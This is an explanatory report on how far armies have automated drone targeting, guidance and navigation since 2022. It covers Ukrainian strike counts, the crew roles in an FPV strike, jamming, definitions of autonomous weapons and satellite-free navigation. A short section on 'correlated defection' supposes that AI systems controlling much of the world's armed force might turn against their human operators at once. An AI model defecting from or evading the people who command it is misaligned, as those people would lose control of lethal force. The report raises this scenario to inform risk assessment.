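# How far armed forces have automated targeting, navigation and attack since the war in Ukraine

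## The drone war, the steps of a strike and the question about defection

Military automation means giving machines tasks in the use of force that people used to do, such as finding a target, steering a weapon or deciding to fire. Most of the evidence on how far this has gone comes from the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, because no earlier war involved so many uncrewed weapons. Much of the rest comes from Israel's software for proposing targets and from Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones. An uncrewed weapon has nobody aboard, but a pilot several kilometres away may still be steering it the whole time. A count of drones is therefore not a count of autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once somebody has activated them.

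### How drones came to dominate

Both armies began to use first-person view (FPV) drones in late 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, and by 2023 both depended on them. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's forward camera. Most are small, single-use aircraft with four rotors that carry an explosive charge into the target.

A dire shortage of artillery shells was a major reason Ukraine turned to strike drones, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?*, which says a halt in American aid from October 2023 made the shortage far worse. Molloy (2026), in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre that draws on 38 interviews, puts Ukrainian output in 2022 at about 5,000 drones from seven companies. In 2025 more than 500 companies made 4.5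 million FPV drones, and the army was using up over 200,000 drones a month.

The large number of drones carrying cameras and explosives changed how other troops fight. The deadly strip along the front is 18 to 24 miles wide, according to a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried as *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. Russian commanders pulled their vehicles back from this strip and sent in small groups of infantry instead.

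Jajcay (2025), who spent six months on an FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025, questions the drones' value in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. Most of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a dropped grenade had already hit. A sortie cost about $500 and a mortar shell less than $100. His commanders used FPV drones partly because they had them, which suggests that some of the drones' dominance, at least at that time, came from availability rather than merit.

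### The ministry's count

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count of verified strikes, meaning drone hits that officials accept after checking video. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) gives the figures up to June, and *the defense forces have struck more than 2 million enemy targets* (UA.News, 2026) gives the ministry's later figures.

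| Month of 2026 | Verified strikes by drones (approximate) | Average per day (calculated from the totals, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | 3,400 |
| February | 105,300 | 3,800 |
| March | 157,200 | 5,100 |
| April | 160,729 | 5,400 |
| May | 181,128 | 5,800 |
| June | 200,218 | 6,700 |
| July | 226,370 | 7,300 |
| August | 252,460 | 8,100 |
| September | 255,930 | 8,500 |
| October | 257,264 | 8,300 |
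| 1–17 November | 97,690 | 5,700 |

That makes just over 2 million by 17 November, compared with about 820,000 in the whole of 2025, according to the ministry's *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results*. Growth almost stopped after August. The drop in November may mean little, because the ministry's early figure for the first half of July (about 90,000) was also well below half the final total for that month.

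In July the ministry credited drones with about 90 percent of all strikes on enemy targets. The higher figure of 95 percent comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, who was no longer defence minister when *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quoted him in September. Both percentages count a strike on a motorcycle the same as a strike on a tank. Molloy cites assessments that use other measures and give lower figures, crediting drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed and about 80 percent of casualties.

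The count rests on a reward scheme called ePoints. A unit records each hit in DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, checks the footage. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to the Washington Post report. In the case it describes, one came from the attacking drone's camera and the other from a surveillance drone that filmed the body afterwards. An accepted hit earns points, which the unit spends on more drones and other equipment in an online shop. Janes, the defence publisher, gives examples from Brave1's director: 12 points for a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. By the spring, nearly 95 percent of the units that fly drones had joined, according to the ministry's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026).

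Two videos are much better evidence than a pilot's word, but these are still the ministry's own figures. The units gain equipment from every accepted claim, the agency that checks the claims also created the competition, and all of them belong to a government at war. The Washington Post's reporters could not independently verify the videos they saw. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish team that analyses the war, told them that the casualty figures combine the dead with the wounded, some of whom may return to the front.

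More than 320,000 of the 2 million targets were soldiers, killed or seriously wounded. Many others were Russian drones. UK Defence Journal (2026) reports more than 260,000 verified engagements against these drones by 11 August, which would be about a fifth of the total at that date if the series includes them all. The series excludes misses.

### One attack, step by step

In an attack with any weapon, a person or machine has to find a target, identify it, decide to attack it, guide the weapon to it and check the result. The military calls these steps the kill chain, and a plainer name is "strike sequence". An ordinary FPV attack with no automation takes more people than one might expect.

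An FPV strike starts with a separate reconnaissance drone, whose crew of two or three watches the Russian side. The crew finds a target when the drone's camera picks up, say, two soldiers moving along a tree line. They pass the location to the tactical operations centre, the command post for that part of the front, where a fire support officer coordinates drones with artillery and other weapons. The command post then asks an FPV team for a sortie.

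RSI Europe, a drone maker that also trains crews, describes the core of such a team as a pilot, a navigator and an explosives engineer. In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots*, a Ukrainian section commander describes the same three roles under slightly different names. The engineer mounts the charge, often out in the open, which can make this the most dangerous job of the three. The pilot flies the drone and may never see the target directly. The navigator leads the team, watches the FPV drone's picture and often the reconnaissance drone's as well, and guides the pilot with directions such as "right of that tree" or "behind that building".

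Identification therefore falls mostly to the navigator. A job advertisement from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, *FPV crew navigator*, lists it among the duties. The decision to attack is harder to attribute to one person. In Jajcay's unit, higher command requested the sorties, but his team declined them when weather, a technical fault or jamming made a hit impossible.

The pilot guides the attack drone until impact. If the radio signal is too weak over the distance, a second pilot keeps a relay drone in the air throughout the operation. A reconnaissance drone then films the result, the navigator logs it, and the footage can be submitted to claim points. In optimal conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact.

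Together, these roles take six to eight people for one drone that will not return. RSI Europe, which sells training and so has a reason to emphasise the crew's importance, says that flying six FPV drones at once takes six full teams. But the soldiers' accounts describe much the same division of labour. Software could take over any one of these jobs and leave the others to people.

### The other drones

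FPV drones took the largest share of Ukraine's drone contracts in the first half of 2026, as Hodunova reported in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026). Heavy bomber drones such as Ukraine's Vampire carry up to 15 kilograms of bombs, mines or supplies and then fly home. Loitering munitions are expendable flying weapons that can search or wait over an area before they attack. Russia's Lancet is the best known, and Molloy describes how Russian crews pair it with a reconnaissance drone. The reconnaissance drone spots a Ukrainian gun that has just fired, the crew sends the Lancet at it, and the reconnaissance drone stays overhead to confirm the damage.

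The types overlap. Some crews land an FPV drone near a road, leave its camera on, and launch it again when a vehicle comes by. Russia launches Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities and power stations, and Ukraine has its own long-range drones. These fly hundreds of kilometres and work more like cheap cruise missiles.

Interceptor drones bring down other drones. Molloy puts their price at $1,000 to $5,000, while an air-defence missile can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025. Typically, a radar crew finds the intruding drone and a pilot flies the interceptor into it. The pilot can now be far away, and the first confirmed interception of that kind took place on the night of 24 March 2026. One of Molloy's interviewees, from a brigade that flies 14 interceptor models, said all producers were working on fully autonomous interceptors "but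 they are not there yet".

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracked Russian launches through October and found that Russia sent about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, while the share of drones that Ukraine stopped fell. Jet-powered drones fly faster, so a human pilot has less time to line up an interception, which is a reason to automate that step quickly.

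### Why jamming pushes armies to automate

All of this manual flying depends on radio. Both armies constantly jam or falsify the radio and satellite signals that weapons rely on, a practice called electronic warfare.

According to Jajcay's statistics, 43 percent of his team's sorties ended in a hit with a working charge. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent, more than half of all the failures. Another 3 percent failed because of Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about, and at least 3 percent more because of interference from other drones. The figures come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting, and equipment has changed since, so they are a weak basis for a general rate, but they give an idea of the size of the problem.

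The link also tends to fail as the drone descends towards its target, because hills, buildings and trees come between it and its pilot. Jajcay's colleagues sometimes dealt with this by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting inertia carry it in after they had lost control. This method works badly when the target is a doorway or a window.

Engineers first tried to protect the drones' radio link from jamming. In 2023 most FPV drones used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy found that by 2025 the drones used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, which forces the other side to field many more jammers. Some drones now hop between frequencies.

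A more thorough remedy for jamming is to replace the radio link with an optical fibre, which the drone unreels behind it. The pilot's commands travel through the fibre, where they cannot be jammed. A Ukrainian radio specialist first documented Russian fibre-optic drones in March 2024, and by January 2026 both sides' models typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres. The spool is heavy and the fibre snags on trees. A human controls these drones as fully as any weapon in the war, so jamming does not make automation necessary.

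Jamming makes automation attractive where a drone cannot be controlled through a fibre-optic cable, such as on a flight to a refinery a thousand kilometres inside Russia. Software can make the drone less dependent on radio signals. It can hold the drone on a target after the pilot has picked it (terminal guidance), or work out the drone's position from camera images when satellite signals are gone (visual navigation). Molloy reports that makers added terminal guidance to FPV drones in direct response to jamming.

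Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to automate tasks besides steering. If jammers cut the link before the drone reaches the target area, no person can pick out the target or approve the attack from the drone's picture, and the sortie fails unless software does those jobs too. Labour is another reason to automate, because training a highly proficient FPV pilot can take months and every hand-flown drone ties up a crew.

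### The question about defection

Concern about advanced AI is another reason, separate from the war, to measure how much of this work machines do. If AI systems came to run a decisive part of the world's armed force, and many of them turned against the people they serve at about the same time because they shared a flaw or coordinated, people might not have enough force left under their own control to stop them. This scenario is called correlated defection, and it depends on several premises about how armies work, any of which could be wrong.

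How near the danger of defection is depends on which steps of a strike machines perform, and in what share of the force. A program that only keeps a drone on target for the last stretch of flight, after a pilot has chosen the target, could do very little by defecting. A program that finds and selects targets on its own could do more, although a person still has to fit the charge and launch the drone. The ministry's figure of 2 million strikes does not show how near the danger is, because the published series does not separate drones that a pilot flew all the way from those that software steered.

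## What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments have not agreed on what counts as autonomous, so there is no common rule for sorting those strikes by how much of the work software did. The two most common definitions, the Pentagon's and that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, are nearly the same. Some researchers set a much higher standard, under which a drone that fits both definitions may not be autonomous.

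### Who selects the target

The current public text of the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The original 2012 directive had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops the word "human". The change probably matters little, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

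Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the Red Cross definition covers a weapon that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. The user therefore neither chooses nor knows the specific target, and does not know exactly when and where the strike will happen. A rough practical test of who selects the target is whether the crew can point to it at the last moment when they can still affect the attack. If they can only describe the kind of thing the weapon will hit, the weapon will select the target.

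Neither definition requires a weapon to be intelligent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A very advanced missile is therefore not autonomous if it can hit only the tank a soldier picked, while a crude device that selects its own targets may be. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

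The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses the target. In the U.S. Department of Defense glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank or a general class of targets is not.

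Some cases are still debatable. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person or the software selected those targets.

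### A more demanding idea of autonomy

In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, uses a different definition of autonomy that it also attributes to the US military. Under this definition, an autonomous system accomplishes goals independently, or with minimal supervision, in complex and unpredictable environments. It has to work out how to reach a goal, whereas an automated system only carries out the steps that people programmed. CSIS judged that AI was not yet good enough for autonomy of this kind.

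The paper treats autonomous weapons as a specialised subset of autonomy, but a weapon can pick its own target without being able to plan anything. The demanding standard can therefore exclude weapons that Directive 3000.09 includes, so the paper's finding does not mean that Ukraine has no autonomous weapons. The paper also found that the systems in use often did not find, select and attack targets by themselves, but that finding is now dated. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link chose its own target in the city of Zaporizhzhia, according to investigators whose findings Hindustan Times summarises.

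Both senses can appear in a single paper. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande wrote after the presidential memorandum of June 2026, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy aboard the weapon itself. It also calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous and states that Russia is already fielding such systems. The first statement probably uses the demanding sense and the others something closer to the Pentagon's, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

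Ukrainians use the term even more loosely. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS did its interviews, and people there often used "autonomous" for any uncrewed vehicle or any drone with some steering assistance. A Ukrainian announcement about "autonomous drones" may therefore refer to drones that a pilot flies by hand.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many officials instead describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised weapons, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy.

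A weapon can be autonomous even with a human on the loop. The directive classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they need no further input to attack. Supervision also depends on a working link, and if jamming cuts the link to a drone that is choosing its own targets, the operator is out of the loop.

People also use the phrases inconsistently. The 2025 CSIS paper describes "human-in-the-loop practices" that let operators override autonomous functions, which is closer to being on the loop. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not use that phrase. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this can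 be a considered decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without manual control of it. An officer who launches a drone at an area after careful thought might meet that standard without seeing the target.

The Pentagon's planners expect to move away from having a human in the loop. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried an account by Bloomberg reporters who had read the document. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but in future systems AI will initiate them while humans monitor. It adds that future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This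 reply can be consistent with the doctrine's forecast because it describes current practice.

### Functions, not machines

A drone can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. One drone can fly its own route but leave the choice of target to a pilot, while another can need a pilot until the last few seconds of flight. In Ukraine, engineers often add these abilities one at a time. CSIS describes modules, made up of a small chip with software and sometimes a camera, that fit onto FPV drones, long-range drones or the gun turrets of ground robots.

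The same machine can also change category with no change to its hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack each target the drone finds. Just Security concludes that users are operating a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

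Autonomous weapons are hard to count from the outside. In a well-known case, a 2021 United Nations report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read a drone's software because it was not encrypted, but investigators will not always have that access.

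Anyone counting autonomous weapons therefore has to specify which automated function they are counting. Six functions cover most of what armed forces have automated or are trying to automate.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Works out the weapon's position and flies it along a route | Chooses the destination |
| Terminal guidance | Holds the weapon on a designated target over the last stretch | Finds the target and designates it |
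| Target recognition | Labels objects in an image as members of a trained class, such as truck or tank | Judges the label and decides whether to attack |
| Target selection and attack | Picks a particular object and attacks it | Chooses the area, the class of target and the time of launch |
| Target nomination | Proposes people, buildings or equipment as targets | Approves or rejects each proposal |
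| Control of many machines by one person | Divides routes and tasks among the machines | Sets the task and watches over the group |

Under the Pentagon and Red Cross definitions, a weapon is autonomous only if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. An army could automate navigation, target recognition and every other function and still own no autonomous weapons. Target recognition comes close to meeting the definitions, though, because a program that can label trucks in a camera image needs little more than an instruction to attack the first one it labels. Observers on the ground cannot see whether a weapon has that instruction.

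Not all researchers divide the functions this way. The 2025 CSIS paper counts steering over the last stretch to the target as part of "autonomous navigation", so its navigation figures partly cover the function labelled "terminal guidance" in the grid.

Target nomination often happens in an office, well before anyone launches a weapon, as with Israel's Lavender software. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, and a program that only lists targets for people to approve is not obviously one. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to widen its definition to include any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without further human intervention. They argue that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that commands it, so rules about the drone alone won't cover it. Their definition would still exclude a program that waits for a person's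 approval.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the wording of both definitions to six weapons. The Harpy is an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that attacks radars.

| Weapon | Functions automated | Autonomous under Directive 3000.09? | Autonomous under the Red Cross definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Selection and attack, by a simple trigger | Outside its scope | Yes, on the wording |
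| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Recognition, selection and attack | Yes, as an operator-supervised weapon | Yes |
| Harpy | Navigation, recognition of radar signals, selection and attack, terminal guidance | Yes, arguably | Yes |
| Long-range drone flying to fixed coordinates | Navigation | No | No |
| FPV drone that holds its lock after jamming | Terminal guidance | No | No |
| Drone sent to an area to find any truck | Navigation, recognition, selection and attack, terminal guidance | Yes | Yes |

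A landmine explodes when something presses on it. The soldier who buried it knows where it will explode, but not when or who the victim will be, so it fits the Red Cross wording even though it contains no software. The directive excludes mines, possibly because other rules cover them, including a protocol to the treaty under which governments are now discussing autonomous weapons.

A missile flying at a ship can leave the crew only seconds to react, so some ships carry a gun with an automatic mode. In this mode, the gun's radar and computer detect the missile and fire at it unless somebody intervenes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) traces the automation of American air defence to SAGE, a computer network that began directing the country's air defences in the late 1950s. SAGE turned radar signals into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed its operators which defences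 were in range, but the operators ordered the attack. The American military later deployed weapons that automated every step of an engagement.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Directive 3000.09 waives this review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects, not people. A ship's gun used only for this kind of defence is therefore an autonomous weapon but exempt from the review.

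The Harpy is a drone that detects an enemy radar's signal, flies into the radar and explodes. Its crew chooses where to send it, but the radar it hits depends on which ones are switched on. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If that is right, autonomous weapons existed about 30 years before those described as the "first" in Ukraine, and such claims can be true only in a narrower sense, such as the first to pick out vehicles by camera. The Harpy has caused less alarm than a drone that hunts for trucks, possibly because civilians are much less likely to be operating a military radar than driving a truck.

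A long-range drone that flies for hours with nobody steering it would still be semi-autonomous under the directive, however advanced its navigation, because a person entered the target coordinates before launch. If the target has moved since then, the drone hits its old location.

The pilot of an FPV drone picks a vehicle, the software locks on, and jamming then cuts the link. Nobody can now call off the attack, but a person selected the target. The U.S. Department of Defense directive lists terminal guidance among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. If the lock slipped and the drone hit a different vehicle, the drone would still be semi-autonomous under the directive, because the definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to attack, and the directive has a separate term, "unintended engagement", for hitting the wrong target.

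The 2012 version of the directive covered almost exactly this situation. If an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon lost communications, it must not attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version replaces this rule with a general requirement that a weapon stop or request more input if it cannot complete an attack as its operators intended, but a drone cannot request input while its communications are jammed.

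"Any truck in this area" is a class of targets, so under the directive's glossary no operator has selected anything specific. The drone is an autonomous weapon even if the area is small and the soldiers who launched it are sure that every truck there is Russian. The same drone would be semi-autonomous if its software had to send back a picture and wait for approval, but jamming makes that exchange impossible.

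### Where the definitions stand officially

The Pentagon's definition may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, and also for systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the short deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire.

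The 90 days ran out in early September, but it is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In October Hindustan Times still described the 2023 wording as American policy and mentioned no replacement. That is weak evidence that the wording had not changed, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The law requires it to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, but not to tell anyone else.

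A revision could move the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it would not lift a ban. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Senior officials have never publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

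The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. In early September 2026 their expert group agreed on a text that sets out what autonomous weapons are and what limits might apply. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for the next step to be a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

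The member states met in Geneva from 16 November until early on the 21st. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

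The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the others its definition covers. A navy could probably keep its automatic guns under those rules, but whether they allowed the drone sent to find any truck would depend on how well its users could predict what it would hit.

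## Navigation without satellites or a pilot

Cruise missiles flew to fixed coordinates with nobody steering them decades before the war in Ukraine, and long-range drones now do the same for far less money. Armed forces have automated navigation more fully than targeting or attack, at least on long flights. Navigating doesn't require a drone to choose its target, so the number of drones that navigate by themselves is poor evidence of how many could choose one.

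### Drift

Most long-range drones find their position from satellite signals. Armies broadcast false signals to mislead the drones, and these also affect civilians. Mediapool's *Мрежа от радиомаяци* (2026), which draws on BBC News Ukraine, describes Kyiv drivers whose phones show their location as Lima, Peru.

A drone that loses its satellite signal can fall back on inertial sensors. Accelerometers measure changes in its speed, and gyroscopes measure its turns. Starting from the last known position, the onboard computer adds up these movements to estimate where the drone is. Jamming doesn't affect this process because it uses no outside signal. But every measurement contains a small error, and these errors accumulate in the estimate.

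Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a drone flying at 180 km/h loses its satellite signal 30 km from its target. One accelerometer reads too high by a constant 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity. Over short periods, the error in position is roughly half the sensor error multiplied by the square of the time:

| Time since the last satellite fix | Error in estimated speed | Error in estimated position |
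|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.06 m/s | 1.8 m |
| 5 minutes | 0.3 m/s | 45 m |
| 10 minutes | 0.6 m/s | 180 m |

Doubling the flight time quadruples the error, so a jet-powered drone flying three times as fast would cover the same 30 km in 200 seconds and be only 20 metres off. Real drones also have gyroscope errors, and cheap sensors can be much less accurate than the one in this example.

A drone that misses by 180 metres may still hit a large refinery, but not a bridge. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said this is why Russia puts optical or radar seekers on the Iskander missiles it fires at bridges. Without satellites, he explained, the inertial system cannot be accurate to about a metre. Adevărul's *Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă*, which carries his remarks, also reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an American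 magnetic sensor on the upgraded Geran-4, a Russian jet-powered attack drone. The sensor is a partial remedy that works with the inertial unit to reduce the drift of its gyroscopes.

Russia's plywood Molniya drone uses a cruder system, an ordinary magnetic compass that an onboard camera checks from time to time, according to TechRadar's *This $2 low-tech upgrade*. A compass gives a direction but not a position, so if nothing on board measures the wind, a steady crosswind of 5 metres per second would push a drone on a fixed heading 3 km sideways in ten minutes.

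### Matching the ground to a stored picture

To correct the accumulated error, the drone needs an outside reference, and it can use the ground, which is always available below it. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the terrain along the route into the drone's memory. In flight, a camera photographs the ground. The computer rotates and scales the new picture to match the stored ones, then scores how well it fits at many possible places on the map. The best fit gives the drone's position.

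Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones compare features such as relief, roads and rivers with satellite images, according to Glavcom's *ШІ проти ворожого тилу* (2026). A developer quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* said his drone can also recognise features such as crossroads and update its position. It can then turn for home or continue through the jamming until the satellite signal returns.

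A camera fix has errors of its own, so the computer normally combines it with the inertial estimate, giving more weight to the more certain of the two. In the example above, the inertial estimate after ten minutes is 180 metres too far east. Suppose a camera match puts the drone 170 metres west of that estimate. If the uncertainty is about 180 metres for the inertial estimate and 20 metres for the camera, the usual formula gives the camera a weight of 180² / (180² + 20²), or about 99 percent. The computer then moves its estimate 168 metres west, which leaves it 12 metres too far east.

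The speed estimate is still wrong by 0.6 metres per second, which would add nearly 40 metres of error over the next minute. The computer can also detect this error from several matches in a row. Once it has corrected both position and speed, the faulty accelerometer adds less than 2 metres of error after one minute but about 45 metres after five, so a drone can navigate for a short time without a view of the ground, but not indefinitely.

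The computer also uses the inertial estimate to choose which part of the map to search. After a long time without a match, it has to search a larger area, which is more likely to contain a second field or village that looks like the one below.

The American Tomahawk cruise missile already had a system of this kind, called DSMAC, in series production in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN. The study emphasises that the newer versions work with an ordinary camera, need little space or power, and can be transferred between types of aircraft.

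### What defeats the camera

Cloud, fog and rain hide the ground from the camera, and an ordinary camera can't see it in the dark. Snow can cover the roads and field edges that a summer picture shows. Open water and large, uniform fields have few features to match. Old pictures are also a problem, particularly where the war has destroyed buildings. Adevărul lists weather, light, changes in the landscape and poor reference images as weaknesses, but gives no failure rates.

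Some of these problems have remedies. Aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse, quoted in UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases*, pointed out that modern systems can use thermal sensors as well as daylight cameras, and that a good database includes pictures from different times of day. He therefore doubted that camouflage would help much. Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* reports talk in Kyiv of dimming the lights on major roads again, as in 2022, if Russia puts optical navigation on more drones. Dimming might help against ordinary cameras, but probably not against thermal ones.

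A defender could try to dazzle the drone's camera with a laser, but Dolintse considers the camera very difficult to hit, so the remaining option is to shoot the drone down.

Russian drones map Ukrainian terrain almost daily, Beskrestnov said in a report by Levycká (2026). He considers Google Earth images good enough for basic orientation, so the flights are probably meant to provide something better, such as recent pictures that show the current season and damage.

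### Other ways to replace the satellites

Ground-based radio beacons are a cheaper alternative. A drone receives signals from several beacons with known coordinates and calculates its distance from each using the signals' travel times. Ukraine uses beacons widely for reconnaissance drones, according to Beskrestnov in UNIAN's *Технологія "Аріадна"* (2026). Russia is considering its own system, Ariadna, for Shahed-type drones and glide bombs. Beskrestnov expects it to work up to about 100 km inside Ukrainian territory, enough to reach many targets but not the far west of the country.

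A drone could also find its position by comparing measurements of the Earth's magnetic field with a map of the field's local irregularities. Beskrestnov considers this the most promising method because, unlike a camera, it does not depend on the weather. It is not ready for mass production, and the magnetic sensor on the Geran-4 does a much simpler job.

The other approach is to protect the satellite signal. Russia's Kometa modules compare what several small antennas receive and can filter out signals from the direction of a jammer. Ukrainian intelligence puts this year's orders from Russian arms makers at well above 100,000 modules, according to UA.News' *The Main Intelligence Directorate (GUR) has uncovered foreign components*. Orders on that scale suggest that Russia doesn't expect to stop using satellites soon. Until recently, Russian drones carried at most 16 of these small antennas,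 but The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone resembles design by Chinese company* describes an array of 32 from a crashed Geran-4.

### What investigators found in Russian drones

The best-documented Russian optical unit is called Susanin. Centrum.cz's *Kyjev shání výrobce ruského modulu Susanin* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence published an entry on it on 5 October 2026. The photographs show a cylinder with a lens at the front. The unit supplements satellite and inertial navigation and keeps the drone on course when they fail. The agency had little information about the unit's origin and asked the public for its manufacturer, country of origin and technical specifications.

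Investigators found Susanin on the Geran-4 and the larger Geran-5. The Geran-5 flies at 450 to 600 km/h, carries about 90 kg of explosive and has a range of nearly 1,000 km. It still has a satellite receiver. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi) reports that a Chinese manufacturer makes the flight computers of both drones specifically for the Russian assembly plant at Alabuga. One Geran-5 from September contained 115 identifiable foreign components, 81 of them American.

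Susanin has no public price. Dolintse estimated that optical navigation modules usually cost no more than $10,000 to $20,000, and the cheapest a few thousand dollars. TSN's *Дрони навчились обходити українську РЕБ* (2026), relaying a Business Insider article, gives estimates of $50,000 to $70,000 for a Geran-4, $100,000 to $115,000 for a Geran-5 and about $2.4 million for a Kh-101, a Russian cruise missile that also matches images of the ground. A $10,000 module would add up to 14 to 20 percent of the price of a Geran-4, which is affordable but not trivial. Russia could buy more than 20 Geran-5s for the price of one Kh-101.

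The computing hardware can be cheaper still. Ukrainian intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for image processing, in Russia's S-71 missile. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská rozvědka* gives a starting price of $249 for the computer and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the find. TASS's *Russia develops Chernozem AI computing kit for drone navigation* reports that a Russian company is also launching a kit called Chernozem, which the company claims can navigate without satellites and recognise objects.

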